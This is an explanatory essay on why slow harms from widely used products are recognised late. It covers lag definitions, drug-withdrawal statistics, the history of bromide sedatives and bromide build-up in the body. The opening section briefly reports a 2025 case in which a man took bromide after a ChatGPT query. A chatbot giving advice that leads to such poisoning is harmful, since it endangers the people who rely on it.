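# Why slow harms from mass-market products are recognised late, and what that means for AI advice

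## What a slow harm is and how the delay is measured

A slow harm is one that appears only after repeated or prolonged use of a product, even though each use seems harmless. Bromide sedatives are a well-documented example. Doctors had described bromide poisoning by 1877, yet the drugs stayed on open sale in the United States until the 1970s. The question is how a product that millions of people use every day can injure some of them for decades before anyone stops it.

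The question used to concern medicines, chemicals and household goods. It now also applies to AI advice, meaning guidance on health, relationships, money, work or beliefs from a general-purpose chatbot. One answer can contribute to an injury, as in the 2025 case of a man who took bromide after a ChatGPT query. It is much harder to find out whether hundreds of individually harmless answers can add up to an injury.

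A slow harm depends on cumulative exposure, the total amount of a product or influence that a person has received over time. In a rare acute reaction the total hardly matters, because the injury soon follows a dose and affects only a few people. For example, a patient mentioned in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) died within minutes of an injection of technetium fanolesomab, an imaging agent, so nobody needed a long study to suspect the injection.

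A manufacturing defect is a fault in the product itself, and it can injure someone on the first day of use. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024) describes power sofas whose illuminated cup holders caused fires. A customer reported one such fire in May 2021, and the company recalled about 253,000 pieces of furniture in the United States in June 2023. The recall came about two years after that report, but the harm had not built up through years of use.

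Some harms take decades to appear but aren't slow harms by this definition. Thorotrast, an X-ray contrast medium that doctors injected from the 1930s into the 1950s, contained radioactive thorium, and a single injection could lead to liver cancer decades later. After the injection, there was no continuing use for the patient to stop. A person taking a daily sedative can stop, and stopping early limits the total dose. So every year of delay in recognising a slow harm adds to existing users' exposure and exposes new users.

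### Four delays that share a name

Latency is the time from a person's first exposure to the appearance of the harm in that person. The other delays occur in the response of doctors, experts and governments. Detection lag runs from the first occurrence of a harm among users to the first credible public warning. Acceptance lag runs from that warning to general agreement that the product is the cause. Action lag runs from that agreement to a measure that reduces exposure. A hypothetical indigestion powder that customers take every day shows how these delays combine.

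| Year | Event | Delay that ends here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | The powder goes on sale | |
| 1958 | A customer who started in 1950 develops kidney damage, the first case anywhere | Latency: 8 years |
| 1967 | A hospital doctor publishes a credible warning about a dozen patients | Detection lag: 9 years |
| 1981 | Kidney specialists generally agree that the powder is the cause | Acceptance lag: 14 years |
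| 1990 | The government restricts sales, and use falls | Action lag: 9 years |

Someone who complains in 1990 that the danger "was recognised late" could mean that the illness took eight years to develop, that doctors overlooked it for nine, that specialists argued for fourteen, or that the government failed to act on an accepted finding for another nine. These delays call for different remedies. A better system for reporting suspected harms might have led to the 1967 warning sooner, but it would not have shortened the delay after 1981. No institution can shorten the latency, though a company can run trials long enough to include it.

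A harm with a long latency is also harder to detect when the product is growing fast. Suppose the number of people taking the powder doubles every year and nobody gives it up. In 1958 only one user in 256 has been taking it for eight years. Even if all of those long-term users fell ill, they would make up fewer than 0.4% of users, and the powder would look safe in a survey of all users.

The dates in real cases are less clear than this. A warning is credible only if it rests on some evidence. Such evidence is usually called a signal, and it suggests a link between a product and a harm strongly enough to justify investigation, without proving it. According to *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, signals come from doctors' case reports, systematic monitoring or the medical literature. The paper also notes that trials before approval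 are poor at finding reactions that take a long time to appear, because the trials are small and short.

To get from a signal to agreement, investigators usually need the background rate, which is how often the illness occurs among people who do not use the product. A dozen cases of kidney damage among powder users mean little until investigators know how many to expect among similar non-users. They can also learn from dechallenge, which means stopping exposure, in one person or a whole population, to see whether the harm recedes. Onakpoya and colleagues recount that new cases of eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a painful and sometimes fatal muscle disorder, fell markedly after the supplement L-tryptophan left the market in 1989.

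### How long the delays have been

The broadest count of delays for medicines comes from Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases for prescription medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn over suspected adverse reactions. For each medicine, they recorded the year it was launched, the year the reaction that led to its withdrawal was first reported, and the year it was first withdrawn in any country.

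The median time from first report to first withdrawal was 6 years. The middle half of the drugs took between 1 and 15 years, so about a quarter stayed on sale for 15 years or more after the first report. The median was 8 years from launch to first report and 18 years from launch to first withdrawal. The medians for the two stages don't add up to the median for the whole period because the figures are skewed. For drugs launched after 1960, the three medians were shorter, at 3, 4 and 10 years. Some drugs took far longer than the medians. The review's data table, *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions*, shows that the painkiller acetanilide was launched in 1886, had its first report in 1940 and was first withdrawn in 1971, in Japan.

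These intervals do not match the lags exactly. The time from first report to first withdrawal combines the acceptance lag and the action lag, and we cannot tell how long each lasted. The time from launch to first report includes the detection lag, but also the wait before the first user fell ill. Onakpoya and colleagues had no information on the gap between a reaction occurring and its appearing in the literature, but they think it unlikely that this affected their results much. That is plausible for a reaction that follows a dose within hours, but it seems doubtful for a slow harm, because doctors may see the illness for years without connecting it to the product, and those years are the detection lag. More recently, *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (2025), a test of a statistical method for finding drug reactions in patient records, also notes limited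 information on when reactions were added to drug labels and even less on when anyone first noted a signal.

Researchers disagree about whether the delays have shortened. Onakpoya and colleagues concluded that first reports now come sooner after launch, but the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently improved. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, regrouped their data by launch period and found that every interval had fallen sharply.

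| Launch period | Medicines | Launch to first report (median years) | First report to withdrawal (median years) | Launch to withdrawal (median years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 | 37 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The top and bottom rows exaggerate the change. The list of withdrawals ends in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 can appear on it only if its delay was eight years or less. Almost all the withdrawals date from 1953 or later, so the 23 listed drugs launched before 1900 generally had to stay on the market for more than half a century to be included.

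The two middle rows are more trustworthy. Three quarters of the drugs launched between 1961 and 1975 were off the market within 22 years, and every drug launched between 1976 and 1990 had at least 23 years in which it could be withdrawn, so the cut-off cannot explain much of the drop from 17 years to 6. Rawson therefore seems to be right about the direction of the change, at least for drugs launched up to 1990. Serious cases still involved long delays. In their 2015 study of medicines withdrawn over deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues found that 38 of 81 products launched after 1950 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

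The end date also depends on the country. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. European countries withdrew 309 and African countries 63, and more often than not the delay after a first report was longer in Africa than in Europe or North America. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden readmitted it in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and India did not act until 2013. Rawson objects that nobody knows how many countries had approved each drug, and that a regulator may strictly limit a drug's use instead of withdrawing it. The United States, Canada and Australia limited the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in this way, while Europe withdrew it. A count of withdrawals leaves out such limits, even where exposure to the drug fell sharply.

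In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. They tracked them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and safety communications. They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the medicines (32%). The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, so withdrawal is unusual even for a drug with a newly recognised risk.

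Later studies of narrower groups found similar or shorter delays. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (2022), which covers US medicines for rare diseases, reports an average of 4.0 years to a first severe safety event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs approved by a fast route; 36 of them had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. Regulators can also be slow to strengthen a warning. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (2021), which covers a class of engineered protein drugs, reports a median of 3.6 years between an ordinary FDA warning and a boxed warning on the same risk.

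### Which harms the figures miss

All these studies can count only harms that somebody eventually recognised. Suppose ten products do slow harm. Investigators recognise the harm from six of them after five years each, while the other four are still on sale and unsuspected after forty. A study of recognised harms will report a median delay of five years, because it leaves out the four products with the longest delays, which have no date of first report. Downing and colleagues started from approvals, which avoids the problem that withdrawn drugs are unusual, but their method still misses unrecognised harms.

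Some harmful products also leave the market without anyone recording the harm as the reason. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counted 166 drugs removed from the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them and manufacturers discontinued the other 88. The discontinuations were often for commercial reasons, sometimes combined with safety problems, and often no exact reason was given.

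A pooled median also mixes injuries that show within days with injuries that take years. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) lists the 22 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 and that were later withdrawn, mostly over safety. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,271 days, about three and a half years. The two longest delays were for synthetic salmon calcitonin, withdrawn over cancers after 21 years, and pergolide, withdrawn over heart-valve damage after 16. One would expect both injuries to come to light slowly. But dexfenfluramine, a slimming drug that also damaged heart valves, was withdrawn after 433 days, so the type of injury does not determine the delay.

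Downing and colleagues' follow-up was too short to capture a delay as long as calcitonin's 21 years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) summarises an older JAMA study that covered a longer period and estimated a 20% chance that a drug would acquire a boxed warning or be withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that most of the drugs withdrawn in Spain after safety alerts between 2013 and 2019 had been on sale for decades.

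Heavy use does not guarantee early discovery either. Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*, studied 15 drugs and one device with very large sales and very serious reactions, and found a median of 7.5 years from approval to the first published report. They chose the cases through their own network of investigators, so the median describes notorious failures and is weak evidence about big sellers in general.

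Prescription medicines differ from typical consumer products because a regulator approves them, a doctor prescribes them, and both have channels for reporting suspected reactions. The 2016 review left out 96 herbal and over-the-counter preparations, the products most like ordinary shop goods. Its medians are therefore more likely to be too short than too long for slow harms from ordinary products.

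Direct evidence from outside medicine is limited and comes largely from campaign groups. The European Environmental Bureau's *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* reviewed 1,109 chemical dossiers and concluded that EU authorities take about a decade to control a hazardous substance. *Commission fails to address delays in the authorisation procedure for chemicals* (2025), from the European Ombudsman, an official body, confirmed part of the problem. It found that the European Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare draft decisions on particularly dangerous chemicals, against a deadline of three months.

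Public Citizen's *U.S. Consumer Protection Officials Wait Months to Notify Public* reports that makers of American household products took an average of 993 days to tell the regulator about a defect after learning of it, and the regulator took another 209 days to tell the public. The companies had been fined for reporting late, so the average delay is probably longer than is typical. These cases also involved defects, and the cause is usually much easier to establish for a defect than for an illness that follows years of daily use.

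## Bromide sedatives, 1857 to 1979

Bromides are salts, usually of potassium, sodium or ammonium, that depress the central nervous system. Americans could get them from a doctor or buy them over the counter. In *The Abuse and Use of Bromides*, the New York doctor Seguin (1877) dated their use in nervous disease to 1857, when Sir Charles Locock gave them for epilepsy and hysteria. *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Forbes, 1979), a report for a US Senate committee, reprints an FDA history that instead credits a "Laycock" in 1843. Seguin is probably right, since he was speaking only twenty years after the event.

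Bromide stopped many patients' fits, and doctors soon tried it on much vaguer complaints. The FDA history dates its use for sleeplessness to 1864. Seguin complained that by 1877 doctors were giving it for an almost endless list of diseases and symptoms, mostly because it quieted people. A doctor or druggist would tell patients who had no definite illness but felt nervous, slept badly or had strange sensations in the head, "Take a dose of the bromides."

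### The first warnings

*Bromide of Potassium Pushed to Its Full Extent* (1869) is an epileptic patient's account of raising his dose. He began in June 1867 on about 20 grains (1.3 grams) a day, and his minor attacks soon stopped. Hoping to stop the major ones too, he worked up to 70 or 80 grains. He began to wake with a struggle, not knowing where he was. A page of accounts that used to take him half an hour now took two or three evenings, and in letters about unpaid subscriptions he wrote "contraction" for "subscription". Then he went away and stopped taking the medicine for a time, and within a week his host told him he looked ten years younger. Afterwards he never took more than 40 grains a day, and he cut the dose whenever he started using the wrong words again.

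This is strong evidence for a single case, because the symptoms disappeared when he stopped the drug and he could then keep them away by adjusting the dose. The other patient's doctor missed the connection. Bailey (1870), in *Temporary Insanity, from the Use of Bromide of Potassium*, describes a man in Knoxville, Tennessee, who became insane that summer while taking 20 grains two or three times a day. His doctor, Boynton, blamed epilepsy, excitement over local politics and religious enthusiasm. Bailey took over the case and reconsidered the cause after reading William Hammond's January 1869 article on the effects of large doses.

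Boynton's second case was a 17-year-old boy with epilepsy who began taking a bromide mixture made up by his brother, a druggist. The boy's fits fell from five or more a day to one in three weeks, but in less than a month he was driving his mother and sister out of the house. This time, Boynton blamed the bromide as soon as he examined the patient. The mixture also contained strychnine. Bailey considered whether it had caused the boy's kicking and running about, but thought the dose was too small.

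Hammond's article is a reasonable choice for the first credible public warning. Nobody knows when bromide first poisoned a patient, but if regular use began in 1857, the detection lag was at most about twelve years.

Eight years after Hammond, Seguin could describe bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning, as a condition with clear symptoms and a well-known course. In its mild form, patients were weak and drowsy, with cold hands and feet, slightly difficult speech, a characteristic breath and acne. Some had taken only moderate doses, but for a long time. Doctors could mistake severe bromism for dementia, mania or general paralysis of the insane, a fatal brain disease later traced to syphilis. Patients with severe bromism and those with general paralysis both had a trembling face and tongue, peculiar speech, an uncertain walk and a failing memory. Seguin listed ways to tell the two conditions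 apart. Irregular pupils, for example, pointed to general paralysis.

Seguin's most striking case, taken from the French doctor Voisin, was a man with epilepsy who had taken 90 to 120 grains of bromide a day (about 6 to 8 grams) for some months. His doctor thought he was going insane and sent him to Paris, where he arrived violently manic and asylum staff diagnosed general paralysis. They stopped the bromide, and thirteen days later he went home quite well. Seguin also foresaw trouble in the courts, since a person with bromism might forget to pay before leaving a shop. One patient had already fallen asleep in a railway station and lost four hundred dollars to a thief.

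Seguin still did not want the drug taken off the market. In epilepsy he deliberately raised the dose until slight bromism appeared, usually held it there for months, and continued treatment for at least three years after the last attack. He thought epilepsy was the only disease that justified this. He objected to the casual use of bromide for nerves and sleeplessness, where patients ran the risk for little benefit.

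### Why ordinary doctors kept missing it

If agreement among specialists counts as acceptance, the acceptance lag had ended by 1877. In ordinary practice it continued for decades, partly because the expected signs could be absent. *Cerebral Excitement Caused by the Bromides* (1882) describes a patient whom Henry Bannister treated with a prescription of Seguin's. The man's fits, which had come two or three times a week, almost ceased, and he had no acne or other usual sign of bromism. But he gradually became self-important and quarrelsome. A doctor could easily have attributed his temper to his epilepsy, except that earlier courses of bromide had also stopped his fits and left him liable to furious outbursts.

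Another obstacle was that bromide worked quickly. *Dangerous Drugs* (1887), an article by a doctor in the British journal *The Hospital*, compares it to a glass of good wine because the patient soon feels better. Doctors know that it will relieve distressing symptoms, so they are tempted to continue it for longer than is safe. The patient, unaware of the risk, holds on to the prescription and keeps taking it week after week, noticing only that the dose has to keep rising.

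In one of the article's two cases, an army major came home from India in 1877, nervous and irritable, and his doctor put him on bromide. At first he was delighted. Two years later, if he missed a dose, his hands trembled, his brain felt "woolly" and his temper was unbearable, and he expected to lose his career. The author stopped the drug and sent him to Scotland. After very distressing withdrawal symptoms, he recovered within three to four months and later returned to his post in India.

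The other patient, a woman of about 46, had a huge pile of prescriptions going back several years, nearly all for large doses of bromide. Her mind was vacant and she could hardly move. She improved markedly when she stopped taking it, probably began again against advice, and died two or three years later. The author named bromide on the death certificate. Her case is much weaker evidence than the major's, because she had also lost large amounts of blood for years, and the author's explanation relied on a theory Seguin had already doubted, that bromide deprives the brain of blood.

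*Some of the Unsuspected Effects of the Bromides* (1896), by the Virginia doctor Hodges, gives the clearest account of the diagnostic error. Hodges thought that when a patient on bromide became irritable, forgetful or low, most physicians blamed the nervous illness they were treating. Hodges admitted making the same mistake, having learned as a student that bromides were harmless. Some authorities still taught this because certain patients had taken large amounts for a long time without injury, but that shows only that some people tolerate the drug.

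One of Hodges's patients was a woman of about 45 who feared she was losing her mind. A year earlier her doctor had prescribed about 80 grains of bromide a day for pelvic pain, and she had kept taking it almost constantly to make sure she slept. She improved markedly within two weeks of cutting down. A month after that consultation, she had stopped the drug entirely and was almost well.

A woman of 65, whom Hodges started on 60 grains a day, did worse. To save her money, Hodges then let her have the salt as crystals, and she raised the dose herself to 150 grains or more. After about two months she tried to drown herself in a river. Her violent behaviour ended when she stopped the drug and came back when she took it again. Symptoms that return when a patient resumes a drug are better evidence against it than recovery alone, since patients sometimes recover for unrelated reasons.

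*Some of the Unsuspected Effects of the Bromides* wrongly lists bromide as an aphrodisiac. Other authorities reported the opposite, and in a 1944 experiment by Jellinek and colleagues, 16 of 78 healthy volunteers said they had lost interest in sex. But the paper's main warning was sound, and two other journals also printed it. Hodges also raised a new concern, that people were buying "headache" and "insomnia" cures that contained bromide, diagnosing themselves and acquiring the habit almost without knowing it. Doctors who never prescribed bromide could therefore have patients who took it every day.

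### A blood test for bromide

Before the 1920s, doctors usually confirmed bromism by stopping the drug and waiting, which required them to suspect bromide already. Between 1925 and 1927, Walter, Hauptmann and Wuth developed a practical way to measure bromide in blood serum. In Hauptmann's version, bromide in the sample formed coloured gold bromide, and the laboratory judged the amount by comparing the colour with a standard solution.

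*Improved Method for Bromide Determination* reports that ordinary salt made the colour lighter in the early test, so saltier samples appeared to contain less bromide. Because serum is salty, comparing it with a standard in plain water would tend to give too low a reading. The remedy was to bring the serum and the standard to nearly the same salt concentration before adding the gold.

Even so, the test was a great improvement, because it let doctors find bromide in the blood of patients who had never mentioned taking it, and follow the level as it fell. Stuporous or deluded patients often couldn't say what medicine they had been taking, and people who bought headache powders might not know they contained bromide. Standard laboratory tests missed the drug because they counted bromide as chloride.

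Bromide displaces chloride in the body and builds up over weeks, faster in people who eat little salt. In a 1927 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Wuth argued that a doctor who ignored a patient's salt intake was relying on luck to avoid poisoning them. Many doctors seem to have needed the reminder, though Hammond, Seguin and Hodges had already published warnings. So the FDA history that Forbes reprints can't be right that doctors had by then ignored the danger for almost a century. Even its own starting date, 1843, was only 84 years before Wuth's paper.

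The public heard about bromide intoxication soon afterwards, in 1930, when Time magazine reported a paper by the Texas doctors Harris and Hauser. Time said the condition had become comparatively frequent because so many people were taking bromide, with or without a prescription.

### How many patients had bromism

Hospitals could now look for bromide in patients whom nobody had suspected of taking it. In 1930 Wagner and Bunbury reported a rate of 7%, or 35 people, among 500 admissions in Colorado. At the Phipps Clinic, a psychiatric clinic in Baltimore, the rate was 2%. Doctors at Boston City Hospital counted 68 cases of bromism from 1931 to 1948, about four a year. Calculating a rate for Boston would require knowing how many patients the doctors examined for bromism.

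Later writers often repeat that bromide accounted for 5 to 10% of psychiatric admissions. The Colorado figure falls within that range and the Phipps figure falls below it, so the share varied by hospital. Writers also differ in what they count. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* (2023), a case report, says that bromide intoxication was not an uncommon reason for psychiatric admission, and then that up to 8% of patients had elevated bromide levels. The 8% figure doesn't measure admissions caused by bromide, because a patient with elevated levels could have been admitted for another reason.

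Suppose that 5% of comparable adults outside the hospital also had raised bromide levels, which is possible because so many people bought the remedy. About 25 of 500 admissions would then have raised levels by coincidence, so if a survey found 35, bromide might explain only about ten of them. If hardly anyone outside had raised levels, bromide might explain nearly all 35.

Even a comparison with people outside the hospital could mislead, because early symptoms of a psychosis often include sleeplessness and agitation, which are also reasons to take a sedative. This is reverse causation, in which the early illness leads people to use the product.

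Doctors usually associated poisoning with a bromide level of 150 milligrams per 100 millilitres of serum or more, though they had seen it at 50, and some patients tolerated well over 150. Experiments added to the uncertainty. In their 1944 study, Jellinek and colleagues gave 78 healthy people enough sodium bromide each day to reach an average of 148. Most only slept more soundly and lost some concentration. The researchers then raised 28 psychotic patients to an average of 228, and had to drop 16 after the fifth week because of toxic signs such as unsteadiness, sleepiness and rashes. Even in that group, the psychotic symptoms did not become prominently worse. Jellinek and colleagues suspected that another factor contributed when someone became psychotic at a level below 200.

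Besides simple dullness and delirium, Levin (1946), in *Transitory Schizophrenias Produced by Bromide Intoxication*, described patients who hallucinated but knew where they were, and others who seemed to have ordinary paranoid schizophrenia until they recovered, usually several weeks after stopping bromide. Levin thought the drug could bring out a latent schizophrenia in people already inclined to it. This view differs less than it seems to from that of Jellinek and colleagues, since such an inclination could be the additional factor they had in mind.

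Levin also allowed for reverse causation. He distinguished these patients from people with schizophrenia who had started taking bromide because they were already ill and had then become delirious as well. To tell the two groups apart, a doctor had to know whether the psychosis or the bromide came first. Recovery after stopping bromide suggests that the drug caused the psychosis but doesn't prove it, because some acute psychoses clear up by themselves.

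Levin advised hospitals to test the serum of every patient with an acute psychosis, not only those whose doctors already suspected bromide, and this advice holds whichever view is correct. Without routine testing, a doctor might think of bromide only when the patient unexpectedly got better, by which time it could be too late to confirm the diagnosis chemically. Doctors at the Paris asylum had faced the same difficulty seventy years earlier and had found the cause only because they stopped the drug.

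### Still on sale

Doctors still missed cases after the blood test became available. *Bromide Intoxication* (Tillim, 1952) found that bromism still occurred in patients under a doctor's care, partly because doctors overlooked the symptoms and did not realise that bromide could worsen the complaint they had prescribed it for. The FDA history describes a study of 27 poisoned patients in which weakness was the most common neurological symptom. It sometimes affected a single limb, as a stroke or brain tumour might. A skin rash would have been a useful clue, but only 1 to 10% of users developed one.

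By the 1950s doctors had largely moved on to barbiturates and newer tranquillisers such as meprobamate. This reduced bromide use without any restriction on it, and the trend could reverse. Tillim warned that tighter controls on barbiturates might lead to more bromism. Most of the remaining use shifted to products sold without a prescription, and the witnesses whose testimony Forbes summarises said that people who treat themselves seldom consult a doctor or report bad effects.

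Doctors had begun to ask for legal controls. *Bromide Intoxication and Quantitative Determination in Serum* (1957) presents five cases and concludes that druggists should not be allowed to dispense bromides without a prescription. It also defends the serum test, then thirty years old, against suggestions that very high readings were mistakes. *Bromide Abuse* (McDanal, August 1974) reports eight more patients and also calls for stricter control. Six of them were housewives, and all but one also abused alcohol. American buyers still had much the same access to bromide as in Hodges's day, apart from a printed caution on the packets.

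### The removal, 1972 to 1979

A review of the whole non-prescription market finally produced a measure that covered bromides. Since 1962, American law had required drugs to be effective as well as safe. Manufacturers argued that drugs already on sale by then were exempt, but the FDA disagreed, and as of 1979 the courts had sided with it. The FDA began the review in 1972. *FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the number of products at 200,000 to 300,000.

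The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* describes three phases of the review. Expert panels assessed the ingredients, then the FDA published a proposal for comment, and finally it issued a rule. The FDA's *Rulemaking History for OTC Daytime Sedative Drug Products* dates these steps to 8 December 1975, 13 June 1978 and 22 June 1979.

The panel found that a single dose of bromide had no effect, while continuous use carried a high risk of poisoning. Bromide was therefore unsuitable for the occasional bad night it was sold to treat, because it worked only if people took it for long enough to be dangerous. The FDA agreed in its 1978 proposal, concluding that bromides had no proper use as non-prescription drugs. It proposed to let some antihistamines stay on sale for three more years while their makers looked for evidence that they worked, but gave bromides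 no such extension.

Most of this reasoning was old. Wuth had explained in 1927 why salt intake mattered, and 17 of the 37 works that the FDA cited on bromides date from before 1955. The newer evidence included a better measurement of how slowly the body clears the drug, published in 1960, and reports of harm to unborn children. One mother who had taken bromide had two normal children, then two sons with stunted growth and small heads. Such reports were a reason for concern about a drug on open sale, but a few family histories cannot establish that bromide causes birth defects.

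The 1979 rule covered every non-prescription product sold as a daytime sedative, not just bromides. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Drug products marketed as over-the-counter (OTC) daytime sedatives* (2013) lists the kinds of claims made for them, such as relief from "simple nervousness due to common every day overwork and fatigue". From 24 December 1979, companies could sell such a product only if the FDA had approved it as a new drug. Sleeping aids came under a separate rule, which was still a proposal when Forbes was writing.

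By then the rule made little difference to anyone taking bromide. According to Forbes, makers had already stopped using it in non-prescription sedatives and sleeping aids. They probably stopped after 1974, when McDanal was still treating new cases. The panel's 1975 verdict is a likely reason, since companies could expect the rule to follow, but demand had been falling since the 1950s and that may have mattered as much.

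### Where the 122 years went

The length of each lag depends on who must agree before the agreement counts as general. By 1877, neurologists such as Seguin regarded the poisoning as established. For ordinary doctors, 1930 is a reasonable date because it follows the blood test and the first hospital surveys, though Tillim's paper suggests it may be too early.

| Delay | Counting specialists' agreement | Counting ordinary doctors' agreement |
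| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection lag | At most 12 years (1857–1869) | At most 12 years (1857–1869) |
| Acceptance lag | 8 years (1869–1877) | About 61 years (1869–1930) |
| Action lag | 98 to 102 years (1877 to 1975–1979) | 45 to 49 years (1930 to 1975–1979) |

On either count, more than a century passed between the first credible warning and the end of open sale. In Onakpoya and colleagues' 2016 review, the median time from first report to withdrawal was 6 years. The length of the bromide delay overstates the harm, because far fewer people took bromide towards the end than in the 1920s. Specialists recognised the poisoning early, and nearly all the delay was in getting other doctors to diagnose it and getting anyone to restrict sales.

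An earlier first warning could have saved at most twelve years. From 1877, doctors could have found many of these cases without a laboratory by asking every confused or melancholic patient what they were taking for their nerves and stopping any bromide for a few weeks.

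## Build-up in the body: why a safe single dose says little about daily use

The 1975 panel found that bromide could be useless in a single dose yet poisonous in continuous use. This is because the body gets rid of it very slowly. Someone who takes it every day still has most of yesterday's dose in their body, and about two thirds of the dose from a week ago.

### How daily doses add up

The body removes most drugs by first-order elimination, which means it removes a constant fraction of the drug present in each period. The more drug there is, the more leaves each day. The half-life is the time the amount takes to fall by half. With a half-life of 12 days, 100 milligrams becomes 50 after 12 days, 25 after 24 and 12.5 after 36.

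Bromide has a half-life of about 12 days in the body. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, gives a figure of 285 hours, or 11.9 days, based on healthy volunteers who swallowed a single dose. In 1979, Forbes had given the US Senate a figure of about 12 days.

At that rate, 2^(−1/12) of the bromide, or about 94.4%, is left after one day, and the body has lost 5.6%. Suppose a person takes one equal dose a day. Just after the second dose the body holds 1 + 0.944 doses, just after the third it holds 1 + 0.944 + 0.944², and so on. After n daily doses the total is

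(1 − 2^(−n/12)) / (1 − 2^(−1/12)).

The numerator of this fraction is the share of the final level reached after n days. As n grows, it approaches 1, so the total levels off at a peak of 1/(1 − 2^(−1/12)), or about 18 daily doses. The person then excretes 5.6% of the bromide in their body each day, which equals the dose they take.

The last column of the table applies this to a 60-kilogram woman taking 80 grains (5.2 grams) of potassium bromide a day, roughly the dose Hodges's patient with pelvic pain took. The calculation uses the volume of body fluid through which bromide spread in the same volunteers.

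| Days of use | Share of final level | Daily doses in the body | Bromide in the blood (mg per litre) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 1 | 140 |
| 8 | 37% | 6.6 | 940 |
| 12 | 50% | 8.9 | 1,270 |
| 24 | 75% | 13.4 | 1,900 |
| 60 | 97% | 17.3 | 2,450 |

One review that Bennekou and colleagues cite lists levels above 500 as toxic and levels above 2,000 as capable of causing severe poisoning. This woman would pass 500 on the fourth day and 2,000 in the fourth week, without ever taking more than she did on the first day. Hodges's real patient probably had a lower level, since she could still describe her fears to a doctor. She may have missed doses or eaten a lot of salt.

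According to Forbes, research suggested that the highest recommended dose of a non-prescription bromide, taken daily, could poison an average adult in about eight days. By then, the amount of bromide in the body would have reached only 37% of the level at which it eventually settles with daily use. Someone who took it daily for two months would have more than two and a half times as much in the body as on day eight.

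By contrast, if a drug has a half-life of six hours, only a sixteenth of each dose is left a day later. With daily use, the total in the body levels off at 1.07 times the daily dose, which is almost exactly the amount present after a single dose.

### What the measurements show

Doctors had evidence of the build-up long before anyone measured the half-life. *What Happens to All the Bromides?*, an article of 1897, describes experiments by a Dr Laubenheimer, who measured bromide in the urine and faeces of people with epilepsy before and during treatment. He found that patients retained large amounts until they were saturated, generally after 14 to 21 days, and then excreted it nearly as fast as they took it. Most doctors had believed that the body excreted bromide quickly.

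With a 12-day half-life, a patient would have reached only 55% of the final level after 14 days and 70% after 21. Laubenheimer's patients may have cleared bromide faster than the modern volunteers did, and with a half-life of five days they would have reached 86% and 95%. Given the chemical methods of the 1890s, "nearly" may also have meant well short of the final level. He was right about the main point, that a patient has far more bromide in the body in the third week of treatment than on the first day.

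Modern trials fit the 12-day figure fairly well. In one that Bennekou and colleagues review, groups of eight people took 5, 24 or 30 milligrams of potassium bromide a day for 20 weeks. Their blood levels stopped rising after six to ten weeks, when, by the formula, they should have reached 91 to 98% of their final level.

In another trial, young volunteers took 9 milligrams of bromide per kilogram of body weight every day for about 12 weeks. The predicted final level was just under 400 milligrams per litre, and the men averaged 344 and the women 394. But 15 more women who took the same dose averaged 638, and the researchers did not discuss why. Eleven of the 15 complained of nausea, and recordings of brain activity showed only small, reversible changes. So two groups taking the same dose can reach very different levels, and a level above 500 does not always cause serious illness.

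### Why salt changes the half-life

The kidneys filter bromide and chloride out of the blood and then take most of both back. Because the two compete to be reabsorbed, the less salt (sodium chloride) a person eats, the more bromide the kidneys take back and the longer it stays in the body. The final level rises almost in proportion to the half-life, so a half-life of 24 days instead of 12 would raise the peak from about 18 daily doses to about 35.

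Chloride intake can have a large effect on how long bromide stays in an animal's body. Fantinati, Priymenko and Debreuque (2021), in *Bromide toxicosis (bromism) secondary to a decreased chloride intake after dietary transition*, summarise a feeding trial in dogs. The average half-life of bromide was 69 days on food with 0.2% chloride, 46 days on food with 0.4% and 24 days on food with 1.3%.

In one reported case, a Tibetan mastiff with epilepsy had done well on bromide until its owners changed its food. The new food contained about half as much chloride. Within two months the dog was disoriented, falling over and trying to bite. Its bromide level was double the last reading, although its vets had not raised the dose.

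The dog's recovery is harder to explain. The vets cut the dose by 15% and told the owners to keep the food the same, which should eventually have lowered the level by about 15%, but it fell by 46% in two months. Something else probably changed too, so the feeding trial is better evidence for the effect of salt than this case.

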